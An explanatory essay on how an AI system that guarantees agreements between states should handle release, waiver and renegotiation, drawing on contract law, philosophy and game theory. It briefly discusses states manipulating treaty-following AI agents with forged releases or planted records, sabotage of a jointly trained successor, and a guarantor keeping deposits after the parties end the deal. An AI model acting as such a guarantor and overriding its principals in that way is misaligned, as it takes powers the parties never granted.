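# Renegotiation, waiver and mutual release of commitments held by an AI guarantor

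## What an AI guarantor would do and why release is a problem for it

An AI guarantor is an AI system that holds an agreement between two or more parties and enforces it. The parties, which may be states, companies or individuals, accept the system in advance and give it the means to enforce the agreement, such as money on deposit, control of some equipment or, in the boldest proposals, an army. It then monitors whether each party keeps its word and penalises any that does not. No such guarantor exists, but since 2025 several researchers have proposed such systems for agreements that no court could enforce, above all those between great powers.

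Parties to an agreement often forgive a breach, soften a term, or find that the arrangement no longer suits any of them. A guarantor is useful because it holds people to their promises after they stop wanting to keep them, so it is unclear what it should do when all the parties who asked for enforcement ask it to stop.

### Why rivals cannot simply promise

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used two gunslingers to illustrate the basic difficulty. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but both would rather leave each other alone than fight a duel. Without an "effective sheriff" they may fail to reach that bargain, since neither has reason to believe the other's promise. People who deal with each other often can usually punish a cheat the next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot.

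In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, and A's share is x. A wins a war with probability p_f if it attacks first, and with the lower probability p_s if B attacks first. War costs A c_A and B c_B. A keeps the peace only if x is greater than p_f − c_A, and B only if x is less than p_s + c_B. No division satisfies both conditions when the advantage of striking first, p_f − p_s, is larger than c_A + c_B.

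Suppose A wins 70 per cent of the wars it starts and 30 per cent of those B starts, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A will attack unless its share is above 0.6, and B will attack unless A's share is below 0.4, so no division prevents war. Yet both would do better with an even split, which gives each side 0.5, than with a war in which both attack at once at even odds, which is worth only 0.4 to each.

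An outside enforcer can close that gap by penalizing whoever attacks. Suppose the attacker also loses a forfeit, the penalty for breaking the agreement, worth F. A's minimum falls by F and B's limit rises by F, so in this example any forfeit above 0.1 on each side makes the even split hold. The attacker must lose the forfeit even if it wins the war, so someone else must hold it.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, and thought it more plausible that they make other disputes harder to settle. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) found a broader mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over assets that bring future power. In each case, power shifts quickly and by a large amount, and the side that gains cannot bind itself in advance.

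People who expect AI to shift power very fast therefore take the problem seriously. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example. The United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, so both should strongly want an even split, which gives each 5,000. If the odds then shift until the United States has a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would want about 9,100 units to give up the race, but the agreement it signed gives it only 5,000. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would do little to deter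 a state in that position from breaking the agreement.

### Three proposals

Forethought's paper considers several ways to hold such a deal together. The United States and China could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, or each could install AI systems that would damage its own side if it defected. They could also jointly build an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them and controlled by AI systems designed to be committed to enforcing the terms. The usual objection to a world police force is that nothing would be more valuable to capture. The paper replies that the motives of jointly designed AI systems could "in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify", but much depends on whether that holds in practice. The author is unsure but more hopeful than not, and worries that human leaders may find the arrangement too strange and untested to accept. For private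 deals, the paper suggests something more modest, an AI arbitrator that judges whether a contract's conditions have been met.

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a short and avowedly speculative essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power attacks a rising one because it cannot trust the rising power's promises. The essay predicts that rivals with capable AI would have their systems negotiate a settlement, then give up their hard power to an AI that would hold it under fixed rules indefinitely. Small agreements would grow into comprehensive ones, because anyone who finds a settlement acceptable would rather rule out force permanently than leave the balance open to later challenge. The essay acknowledges that this could entrench whoever is strong when the agreement is signed, including leaders who expropriate everyone else. One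 reader objected that rising stakes might as easily drive frightened governments to war first. The essay grants that faster change makes commitment harder, and replies only that it also adds pressure to negotiate.

That settlement is attractive because it is permanent, but this leaves the parties little room to change their minds later. According to a footnote, parties who value a flexible future could keep some matters outside the deal. That protects only the matters they thought to exclude, so it doesn't help if they later regret a term they included.

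*Treaty-Following AI* (2025), an article published by the legal research institute LawAI, proposes a guarantee that relies on AI agents refusing to breach treaties, rather than on a central enforcer punishing breaches. Each state would deploy its own agents, which would follow their government's orders except where an order, or a step towards carrying it out, would breach a designated treaty. In the simplest version, the agent reasons in writing before it acts. It checks the goal for treaty problems, identifies the provisions that may apply and compares plausible readings of them. Where the text is unclear, it may turn to other rules of international law or to the rulings of an arbitral body. It then estimates how likely the act is to breach the treaty. If the risk exceeds the acceptable level, which the treaty can define, the agent refuses and looks for another way to achieve the goal.

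The article leaves open when and how such treaties should permit withdrawal, derogation (suspending a duty, for instance in an emergency) and reservations (a state's exclusion of particular provisions as they apply to it). It says a patchwork of reservations or partial amendments need not be a problem for the agents, so long as each one knows which version of the treaty applies to its state. But someone has to tell each agent which version that is. If each government can load a new text with a duty removed, the treaty constrains none of them. If the agent accepts a change only when every party has signed, it needs a way to recognise a genuine signature. The article also notes that under international law, interpreters must consider the parties' later agreements and practice, so agents need current records, and a state could plant false ones to influence how they interpret the treaty. It suggests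 limiting the agents to authenticated records. A forged release would be the simplest attack of this kind and probably the most rewarding for the state.

### What the proposals assume about trust

Each proposal requires rivals to check a machine before they rely on it, but the proposals differ in how much checking they require. Forethought's proposal relies on the rivals designing the enforcer together. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not by itself reveal how it will act, and that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. It argues that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative, and that AI systems could reach that level by inspecting one another or holding weights in joint custody.

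The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* requires each state to know that the other's agents obey the treaty, even though they run on networks that outsiders never see. States would have to establish this again each time a new model replaces the old one. The article suggests possible tools, such as checking that the weights in a data centre match an approved model, but calls the problem unresolved. It also judged the agents of late 2025 too brittle and unreliable for direct use.

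Work on verifying AI treaties gives reason for caution about AI guarantors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls it "extremely difficult" to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust with enforcement, and proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips as a substitute. Those chips need enclosures that can withstand a determined state, so the major powers would have to trust the hardware instead.

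A related report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), separates agreements in which the chips only verify compliance from those in which they enforce a ruleset. Anni Leskelä's earlier essay, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, drew a similar distinction between an arbitrator that verifies commitments and one that punishes defectors. Leskelä thought agents with unusual preferences would accept the verifier more readily. Several agents of similar ability could build it together and be fairly confident that none had secretly biased it. But it would have to stay far more capable than the agents it judged, and running it might take more resources than the agreements were worth.

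Release is harder when an AI guarantor enforces commitments than when it only verifies them. If it only reports a violation, the injured side can forgive the violation by doing nothing. Ordinary contracts work in much the same way, since a court does not act until somebody sues, and two firms that no longer want a contract can let it lapse without asking anyone. If the guarantor enforces automatically, the parties can forgive a violation or let a commitment lapse only when the guarantor is designed to hold off, so its designers have to decide beforehand when it will.

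### A border zone, and the words for changing a deal

Two neighbouring states agree to keep a strip of land along their border free of troops. Each leaves a deposit with an AI guarantor, which monitors the strip. A state that sends soldiers in loses its deposit. The people who live in the strip are beneficiaries of the agreement, which protects them although they did not sign it.

The deposit is an example of what international relations scholars call tying hands, a loss that a party suffers only if it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) points to a weakness in such collateral when AI may change the balance of power. A sum that looks large today may be trivial to a state that later grows very rich. The border states might therefore have good reason to revise their agreement, even if neither has broken it, to keep the deposits large enough to deter a breach.

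A *release* ends an obligation before the party bound by it has performed. One state grants a release when it tells the guarantor that the other no longer has to keep its troops out. If each frees the other, the release is mutual and the agreement is over. A *waiver* gives up a right under the agreement, typically after a breach. For example, if soldiers cross into the zone, the injured state may ask the guarantor to leave the offender's deposit alone. The duty to stay out continues, and the offender can still lose its deposit for the next crossing. *Rewriting*, which lawyers call modification, replaces terms with new ones by consent, for example by narrowing the zone or admitting border police. *Renegotiation* is bargaining over any of these changes once an agreement is in force. If it fails, the old terms stand.

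Two other ways out of an agreement look similar but raise different questions. In a *withdrawal*, one party decides on its own to leave. The agreement may allow this, perhaps after a notice period, but if it doesn't, leaving is a breach. At 99 per cent odds, the American side would like to withdraw from the even split, and the trailing side has every reason to object. If the agreement has no exit clause, the guarantor can simply refuse. Its decision is harder if the trailing side also signs the release.

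A *finding that the agreement was void* from the start needs nobody's consent. An adjudicator examines how the parties made the agreement and concludes that it never bound them. Forethought notes that courts can already free a party on grounds such as duress, mistake or unconscionability (terms too unfair for a court to uphold), but only in fairly extreme cases, and that poor judgement alone is not enough. Suppose one state's troops crossed the border last month. If the agreement was void, the crossing was not a breach and the state gets its deposit back. If the two states instead release each other today, the crossing is still a breach, and the penalty stands unless the injured state also waives it.

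| Act | When it happens | Who must agree, in a simple two-party deal | Effect in the border zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Before performance is complete | The state giving up its claim; both if the release is mutual | The duty to keep troops out ends |
| Waiver | Usually after a breach | The state whose right it is | The offender keeps its deposit and the duty continues |
| Rewriting | While the agreement is in force | Both states | New terms replace the old ones |
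| Withdrawal | While the agreement is in force | The departing state alone | Lawful exit if the terms allow it, otherwise a breach |
| Finding of voidness | At any time, looking back to the signing | Neither; an adjudicator decides | No duty ever existed |

The third column is only a starting point. It leaves out the people living in the zone, who could lose their protection without a say, and it holds only if a signature shows real agreement.

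### Three policies for the guarantor

The simplest policy is to release the parties whenever they all ask. The guarantor then enforces the agreement for exactly as long as at least one signatory wants it enforced, and the states keep control of their agreement. But each state can foresee this. If a government considering sending in troops thinks it could later pay or bully its neighbour into a waiver, the deposit deters it less.

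Under the opposite policy, the guarantor never releases anyone, so nobody gains by pressing a neighbour for forgiveness. But suppose a flood strikes the zone and only the two armies have the boats and helicopters to reach the villages. Both governments and the villagers want the soldiers to go in, but if they do, the guarantor will take the governments' deposits. The governments may keep the soldiers out to avoid losing that money.

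A guarantor could instead release parties only on certain conditions. It might wait some months before acting on a request, allow changes to some terms and not others, or first test whether each party's consent is genuine. Forethought's suggestions of renegotiating in stages, and of clauses that void a deal if a later AI model finds it ill-conceived, are also forms of conditional release. A guarantor can apply some conditions mechanically, such as a waiting period, but others require it to judge motives, pressure and harm. Applying those gives it discretion over the parties, who may have accepted it as guarantor because it had none.

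## Who holds the power to release a commitment

A lender can forgive a loan, and a friend who no longer needs a lift from the airport can tell the driver to stay at home. Both could insist on performance, but can instead end a duty that the borrower or driver could not end alone. The legal scholar Aditi Bagchi describes the usual view in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, which is that promisees (the people who receive promises) have the power of release simply because they are promisees.

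Most agreements contain promises in both directions. In the border-zone example, two states, North and South, each promise to keep troops out of the strip. If each releases the other from that promise, an AI guarantor seems to have nothing left to enforce.

### The argument for joint release

The argument that the two states wrong nobody by doing this has three premises:

1. Each duty under the agreement exists for the sake of the party to whom another party owes it.
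2. A party may give up what belongs to it, including a claim on someone else.
3. In a mutual release, every party gives up all its claims.

If all three hold, no duty remains, and everyone who could have complained of a breach has agreed to the release.

The first premise needs the most care, because an agreement can concern people to whom it gives no claim. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, gives the example of a promise to water someone's petunias. A promisor who forgets wrongs the owner, not the plants. The villagers in the border strip have far more at stake, but if North and South made their promises only to each other, the agreement gives the villagers no claim either. If the states also owe the villagers something, they cannot cancel that obligation by agreeing between themselves.

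The second premise is true of debts and most promises, but Muñoz doubts that it is true of everything. Someone who consents to a flick on the arm is not wronged by it, but a person who kills or tortures for fun wrongs the victim even if the victim agreed. Muñoz suggests that some duties are too important to waive, at least for trivial reasons, but admits to having no theory of which ones. A duty to keep soldiers out of a strip of land looks more like a debt, though that depends on what the soldiers would do there.

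Sometimes a promisee ought to release the promisor. Bagchi reports the legal philosopher Dori Kimel's view that when a promise proves especially burdensome, the relationship between the two people usually obliges the promisee to grant a release. In the case of the flooded border zone, North and South should release each other so that the rescue can go ahead. A guarantor that disregarded their releases would block something they owe each other.

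In "Applications", the fifth and last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who have made an engagement "in things which concern no third party" must be free to release each other from it. Limiting mutual release to such engagements fits the chapter's first maxim, that individuals do not answer to society for actions that concern nobody's interests but their own.

Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man uses his freedom once to give up all later use of it. He thought the same reasons applied far more widely. Release was easy to justify when all the parties agreed to it, but Mill also doubted that any contracts, except those about money or money's worth, should leave a party no liberty at all to back out alone.

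The agreements that people want an AI to guarantee are rarely so easy. A pact between two great powers about advanced AI would concern nearly everyone alive. Mill's sentence supports letting the two powers release each other as far as their own interests go, but it doesn't settle whether outsiders should have a veto, a hearing or no say at all.

### Hobbes's objection

If the parties can always end their agreement together, did it ever bind them jointly? Thomas Hobbes raised this doubt about rulers in *Leviathan* (1651). A sovereign who can repeal any law can escape any that trouble him, so Hobbes concluded that the sovereign was never subject to them, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes the rest of the passage, in which Hobbes extended the point to everyone, arguing that whoever can bind can also release,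 so a promise that someone makes only to himself does not bind him.

North and South together are in the sovereign's position, because they made the agreement and can end it whenever both wish, and in the simple case nobody else has a claim under it. North alone is not, since it cannot repeal its promise to South. Rousseau made the same distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*. A citizen can owe duties to the sovereign people, because the citizen is only a part of it, but the sovereign people cannot owe duties to itself. On this view, the agreement binds each state to the other but does not bind the pair, so a guarantor that refused their joint request to end it would be enforcing a duty that nobody has.

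The twentieth-century philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can owe a duty to himself. A duty to someone gives that person a right, he reasoned, and whoever has a right can give it up and release the other person from the duty. But nobody can release himself from an obligation. The philosophers who answered Singer were mostly thinking of private resolutions and the care of one's own health, but their answers also apply to parties who together owe a duty and hold the power to end it.

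The simplest answer is that a duty binds until someone ends it. Connie Rosati, whom Muñoz quotes, points out that nobody doubts this about ordinary promises. A promisee can release the promisor at any moment, yet "so long as the promisee has not released the promisor, she is indeed bound". Rosati sees no reason to treat promises to oneself differently. G. A. Cohen had made the same reply to Hobbes, arguing that a law that covers the sovereign binds the sovereign until it is repealed.

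Muñoz also shows that Hobbes's principle is not a truth of logic. Translated into the logic of permission, the principle is that if it is permissible to make an act permissible, the act is already permissible (◊◊p → ◊p, where ◊ means "permissibly"). Suppose Carol owns a bike, and her neighbour has not asked to borrow it. The neighbour may ask, and may ride it once Carol agrees. So it is permissible to make the ride permissible, but riding off on the bike is still wrong until Carol agrees.

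For the same reason, a mutual release in the border zone does not excuse an earlier crossing. The states could have signed the release before the soldiers went in, but did not, so the duty still applied when they crossed.

### What the answer leaves unsolved

Muñoz thinks a better objection remains, and concedes much of it. Suppose someone has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows that the friend would happily make other arrangements if asked. The promisor owes the lift until the friend releases them. But the duty gives the promisor no reason to drive, only a reason not to stay at home without asking first. Muñoz holds that a real reason against an act must keep its force even if the agent does the act. This duty fails that test, because a promisor who decides not to drive will call the friend and be released.

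This is a serious concession for North and South as a pair. Once both would rather have troops in the strip, their agreement gives them no joint reason to keep the troops out, only a reason to sign the release before the troops go in. North still has its own reason to comply if South would refuse a release. But if South forgives easily, North is in much the same position as the airport driver, and it gives its duty less weight even before it asks for a release.

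The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Schofield's objection that a duty to oneself is not a duty if one can release oneself from it, because part of having a duty is being unable to escape it by an act of will. One reply is that an act of will may not be enough. Kanygina argues that people release themselves only when they decide autonomously, so a diabetic who talks herself into a piece of cake out of weakness still fails in a duty to herself. Agreements between states are better protected because release requires decisions by two governments with different interests, so Schofield's objection applies only when both want to be released.

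Schofield's own theory might restrict the states even then. It holds that people can owe duties to themselves at a later time, and cannot waive those duties now because they cannot yet take up the perspective from which they will feel the harm. By the same reasoning, today's governments could not release each other from terms that protect their countries in twenty years. Muñoz objects that the theory would make it wrong to remove a crooked wisdom tooth, since the patient cannot consent now to being sore later. The objection applies here too, because almost any change to a long agreement makes the parties worse off in some way at some later time. A guarantor that waited for the parties' future consent would therefore block good changes along with bad ones.

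Margaret Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* (2015) likens the parties' power over their agreement to a person's ordinary power to change her own mind. Suppose Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because her decision still stands. She could have changed her mind at any point, and then walking the other way would not have been a mistake. A joint commitment is the equivalent for two or more people. They create it by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together, as when one person asks another to dance and the other accepts. They can rescind it together, but none of them can rescind it alone unless they have some special understanding.

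Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, explains why one party to a commitment may object when the other withdraws without their agreement. In one example, José and Marta are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta can complain that he should have got her agreement first, because she co-authored the commitment and helped settle what both of them ought to do.

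Gilbert's account supports half of Hobbes's conclusion. The agreement between North and South constrains them until they change their minds together, just as Sophia's lunch plans constrain her until she changes her mind. But neither state can release itself alone. Gilbert also separates the duty from morality. People who have planned a crime together have standing to demand that each does his part, although they should not make the demand. The existence of a commitment is therefore, by itself, a poor reason to enforce it. The lack of a signed release also does not prove that a commitment still exists, because unexpected events can dissolve one too, as *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* argues.

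### How the law settled it

Courts have faced the same problem with contracts that restrict their own amendment. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), a mining company sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate some claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and allowed waiver or alteration only in a signed writing. Beatty and a partner bought rights in other nearby claims. The company's president and general manager consented, but apparently only orally. When the company later acquired those claims, it argued that Beatty had to give up his profit because he had no written consent.

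The New York Court of Appeals let Beatty keep his share, $27,300 in cash and 5,460 shares of stock. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "those who make a contract, may unmake it" and that a clause forbidding changes "may be changed like any other".

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, gives a more general version of the rule, under which parties "cannot by agreement preclude themselves from varying their duties to each other" (section 311, comment a, quoted in Davis (2006), *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*). Parties who agree to an anti-modification clause are trying to do exactly that. Davis searched two legal databases and found no reported case in which anyone had asked an English or American court to enforce such a clause in a two-party agreement. The rule therefore rests on disputes about oral changes, like Beatty's, and on the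 judges' reasoning in those cases. Critics of the rule include the legal scholar Christine Jolls, who argues that parties may do better if the law lets them give up the power to change their contract.

Mutual cancellation is simplest early on. In *Rodgers v. Rodgers* (1923), the New York court saw no reason why parties may not cancel a contract before any breach, while neither has completely performed. Later, a release that looks equal may favor one side. If North has already dismantled its bases and South has yet to start, both formally give up the same claim, but only North has already done what it promised in exchange.

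English law has departed from Cardozo's position in one respect, by enforcing clauses that require changes to a contract to be in writing. MWB, which ran serviced offices in London, licensed space to Rock Advertising, which fell more than £12,000 behind with its fees. The trial judge found that MWB's credit controller had agreed by telephone to let Rock spread the arrears over the rest of the term. Her boss rejected the plan and MWB locked Rock out. The contract required both sides to sign any variation in writing. The Court of Appeal held that the oral deal had dispensed with that clause, but the Supreme Court disagreed. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited*, Lord Sumption (2018) reasoned that such a clause makes oral changes invalid rather than forbidding them. He saw nothing incoherent in that, since a United Nations convention on international sales, ratified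 by 89 states, already gave effect to such clauses.

The ruling limits only the form of a change. MWB and Rock could have rewritten anything in their contract, including the clause itself, with two signatures. But a lawyer might use Sumption's reasoning to defend a ban on all changes, because he wrote that the parties' autonomy operates until they make the contract, "but thereafter only to the extent that the contract allows". Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result for narrower reasons, would have rejected that defence. He thought it "conceptually impossible" for parties to impose a scheme on themselves that they could not abandon unanimously. In his view, a clause about form binds the parties until they all agree to drop it, which they can do by any means the general law permits, even in conversation, if they actually address the point.

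Without claiming any power over the parties, an AI guarantor could accept only releases that both governments have signed with cryptographic keys registered at the outset. This rule would guard against forgeries and officials who exceed their authority. It would need an exception like the English doctrine of estoppel, which can stop a party from insisting on a formality after leading the other side to rely on an informal change. Sumption required clear words or conduct showing that the change was valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself. Without an exception, South could telephone North to invite its soldiers in to rescue flooded villagers, then claim the forfeit because neither government had signed a release.

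States are even less able to make a treaty that they cannot later agree to end. Article 54(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows termination "at any time by consent of all the parties", after they consult the other contracting states. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the rule, considered that it applies whatever the treaty provides about its own termination. The Commission also rejected the theory that states must end a treaty in the same form they used to make it.

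The Commission considered one exception, under which terminating a treaty would have required the consent of at least two-thirds of the states that had adopted its text, for some years after its adoption. The reason was that states that had not yet joined had an interest in the treaty's survival. The Commission dropped the idea as an undesirable complication, and knew of no case in which the question had caused difficulty.

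Under international law, states cannot contract out of peremptory norms, even by unanimous consent. These are rules the international community as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. If North and South had copied such a norm into their agreement, a mutual release would end the agreement but leave the norm in force, because its authority did not come from their consent.

### Whether acceptance gives the guarantor a power of its own

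Suppose North and South both sign a valid release and the guarantor refuses to act on it. The guarantor would be entitled to refuse only if it held a power that the two states together lack. Its acceptance of the job is a weak basis for such a power. If the guarantor promised each state that it would enforce the agreement, the states can release it from that promise because the promise was made to them.

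Davis reaches a similar conclusion about human arbitrators. The parties could instruct an arbitrator to disregard any later change to their contract, but they could then amend the arbitration clause and remove the arbitrator's jurisdiction. Davis notes that the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had suggested that arbitration agreements can make a contract immutable. Davis's objection relies partly on the fact that courts enforce an award only if it is based on a valid arbitration agreement. An AI guarantor that already holds the deposits needs no court, so it could keep collecting forfeits after the parties had dismissed it, though that would show only that it had the means to do so.

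The parties might try to give up their power of release. Muñoz reports that Daniel Kading, one of Singer's early critics, described two ways in which a living promisee could lack this power. The promisee might have promised the promisor not to use it, or might have transferred it to a third party. A promise not to release cannot stop the two parties if both want the release. If South promises North never to release it, North can waive that promise, and South can then grant the release. A further promise not to waive the first one can be waived in the same way.

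A transfer to the guarantor is more promising, because neither state would then hold the power to release the commitment. Whether it can succeed depends on what it means to owe a duty to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two families of theory on this question. Interest theories tie the duty to the good of the person it is owed to. A guarantor with no stake in the border strip hardly fits, and looks more like an agent holding the states' power for them, which they could ask for back. Standing theories tie the duty to control, such as the authority to demand performance or waive it. On those theories, the states could make the guarantor the holder of the claim by handing over that control.

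Gilbert's work suggests that the parties could instead rescind the joint commitment that gives the guarantor its authority. If a couple agree that one of them will decide where they go, that person's authority rests on a joint commitment, which the two of them can rescind together. North and South can likewise withdraw the guarantor's authority without asking it, unless it is a party to the commitment that appointed it, in which case it must take part in any rescission. Gilbert developed the account for human beings, who create joint commitments by expressing their will, and it is unclear whether an AI system could do the same.

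An AI guarantor's authority might also come from a legislature above the parties. Briggs observed that a statute requiring certain formalities binds private parties because only the legislature can release them from it. A national law could give an AI guarantor that kind of authority over two companies. No legislature has authority over two great powers, and if they created one, they could abolish it by the same mutual consent.

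Unless the parties provide otherwise, they keep the power to end the agreement. If they want a guarantor that can refuse them, they have to say so when they make the agreement and give a claim either to the guarantor or to outsiders such as the villagers. Trust law already lets people give up the power to take back their property in roughly this way. Without such a grant, a guarantor that keeps North's deposit for troop movements after both states have ended the agreement is taking money it has no right to.

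## Why a penalty that can be forgiven deters less

Because North and South can release each other, a government considering sending troops into the border zone cares less about the size of the deposit than about how much it will lose after the two governments negotiate.

### The border zone in numbers

Suppose each state gets 0 if both keep their troops out. A state that sends troops in alone gains 6, and its neighbour loses 8. If both send troops, each ends at −2. With no guarantor, a state does better by sending troops whatever its neighbour does. It gets 6 instead of 0 if the neighbour complies, and −2 instead of −8 if the neighbour does not. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore breach and end at −2, although both would prefer 0.

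Now each state leaves a deposit of 10 with the guarantor, which destroys the deposit of any state that breaches. A state that breaches alone ends at 6 − 10 = −4, which is worse than the 0 it would get by complying. If both breach, each ends at −12, whereas a state that complied while its neighbour breached would end at −8. Compliance is now the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the neighbour does.

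If the two states can waive the penalty, breach becomes dominant again. When North has crossed and the guarantor is about to destroy its deposit of 10, South can sign a waiver in return for a share of the money. If they split it equally, North recovers its deposit and pays South 5. North then ends at 1 instead of −4, and South at −3 instead of −8, so both gain by signing. North can work this out before it crosses, and 1 is better than the 0 it would get by complying. If South breaches as well, the states can waive each other's penalties without payment and each ends at −2, whereas North would have ended at −3 by staying out. Both states therefore breach and finish at −2, as they would have without deposits.

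The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let the forfeit be F, and let s be the victim's bargaining share, the fraction of the saved money that it can get for its signature. A lone breacher pays sF for the waiver and ends at 6 − sF, so compliance is better if sF is greater than 6. If the neighbour breaches, joining in gives −2 and staying out gives −8 + sF, which leads to the same condition:

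victim's share × forfeit > gain from breach

If the two sides bargain as equals, the forfeit must be above 12 to deter, twice what would be enough if nobody could waive it. If the victim gets only a tenth of the savings from a waiver, the forfeit must be above 60. If the victim gets none of the savings, no forfeit is large enough.

South's share could quite possibly be near zero. South gains nothing when the guarantor destroys North's money, so if North can make one final offer, South should accept almost any sum to waive the forfeit. A weak state with foreign troops already in the zone may be in that position, in which case the forfeit protects it less than it would protect a strong victim.

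### Paying the forfeit to the victim

Both states can gain from a waiver only because destroying the deposit wastes 10 that they could share. If the guarantor instead pays the deposit to the victim, nothing is wasted. A waiver would then save North 10 and cost South 10, so South will not sign for less than 10 and North has no reason to offer more. If North alone breaches, it ends up with −4 whether or not they negotiate.

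The table compares the designs, with a forfeit of 10 and North's payoff first.

| Outcome | No deposit | Destroyed, no waiver | Destroyed, waiver with equal split | Paid to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only North breaches | 6, −8 | −4, −8 | 1, −3 | −4, 2 |
| Both breach | −2, −2 | −12, −12 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

When both states breach under the last design, the two payments cancel. Compliance is still dominant, because a state whose neighbour crosses ends at 2 if it stays out and at −2 if it crosses too. Any forfeit above 6 makes compliance dominant, and the victim's bargaining skill no longer affects the result.

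But at a forfeit of 10, if North alone breaches, South ends up with 2, compared with 0 under peace. South would therefore profit from provoking a breach, perhaps by moving the markers on an unclear stretch of border until a patrol strays across. The states can remove that temptation by setting the forfeit between 6 and 8. At 7, a lone breach by North leaves both states at −1, so both prefer peace. Such a range exists whenever a breach hurts the victim more than it helps the offender. Finding it is harder, because each government has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

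False accusations need a separate remedy. A crossing that never happened does South no harm, so South would keep the whole 7. If the guarantor accepts faked evidence one time in ten, and South pays a fine whenever the guarantor rejects it, a fine of 0.8 is enough to make faking evidence unprofitable. If the guarantor accepts it half the time, the fine has to exceed 7.

Destroying a forfeit, rather than transferring it to the accuser, prevents the accuser from profiting only if nobody can waive the penalty. With equal bargaining power, the accuser can charge 7 to waive a destroyed forfeit of 14, the same amount it would receive from a transferred forfeit of 7. In general, if the accuser's bargaining share is s, a destroyed forfeit of F that the parties can waive creates the same temptation to provoke or invent a breach as a transferred forfeit of sF. If South enjoys North's losses for their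 own sake, it may accuse North even when the guarantor destroys the money, though it will also charge more for a waiver.

Compensation can also lead victims to invest too much. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) describe an older finding that full compensation for breach of contract pays the victim the returns on its investment even when the investment has no social value. South might build expensive roads and depots that are useful only if the zone stays empty, knowing that North will have to pay for them if it doesn't stay empty.

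Giving the money to an outsider, such as a charity or a fund for the villagers, would avoid rewarding South but bring back the original problem, because North and South could again save 10 between them by signing a waiver. A mixed design can work if South's share alone exceeds 6. The guarantor can then destroy the rest or give it away, and the penalty will deter even if South bargains badly.

### Punishment in a long relationship

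Neighbours deal with each other year after year, so they can also punish a breach by withdrawing cooperation. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the players face the same choice in every round. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now.

The best-known threat is the grim trigger. Both states stay out of the zone until one crosses, and after that both send in troops every round forever. With the border-zone payoffs, this deters a breach if δ is at least 3/4. The threat is also credible by the usual test, subgame perfection, which requires that no player would gain at any point by departing from the plan alone. Once both armies are in the zone, a state that pulled out alone would see its payoff fall from −2 to −8.

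In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) doubted that players who can talk to each other would carry out such a threat. After one breach, the injured player might propose overlooking it and going on as before. Both players would rather get 0 each round than −2. They believed before the breach that cooperation would work, and one act of cheating gives them no reason to think it impossible now.

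Their remedy is a stricter test, under which a subgame-perfect plan is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it can never reach a point where both players are strictly worse off than at another point it can reach. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently reached the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the rounds before a breach to the rounds after it.

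Farrell and Maskin then worked out which results patient players can sustain under this test. Suppose players i and j normally get v_i and v_j. For each player i, there must be a pair of actions for punishing i that meets two conditions:

1. The most that i could get by cheating during the punishment is less than v_i.
2. The player who punishes, j, gets at least v_j.

Apart from borderline cases, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. (*A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) found and repaired a mistake in one step of the proof, and the result stands.) The first condition makes the punishment hurt. The second is needed because if j lost by punishing, both players would gain by stopping and would agree to stop.

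The border zone agreement passes the test. If North breaches, it must keep its troops out for the next round while South sends its own in. South gets 6 in that round instead of the usual 0, so it has no reason to forgive the breach. North gets −8, and could get only −2 even by cheating. If North refuses the penalty, it must start the penalty again. North gains 6 from the breach and loses 8 one round later, so it gains nothing overall if the discount factor δ is at least 3/4.

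That is the same threshold as for the grim trigger, so the stricter test makes cooperation no harder for the two states to sustain. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with proving this for the prisoner's dilemma and call the result atypical. The villagers might object to the arrangement, since the penalty for one army's intrusion is an intrusion by the other.

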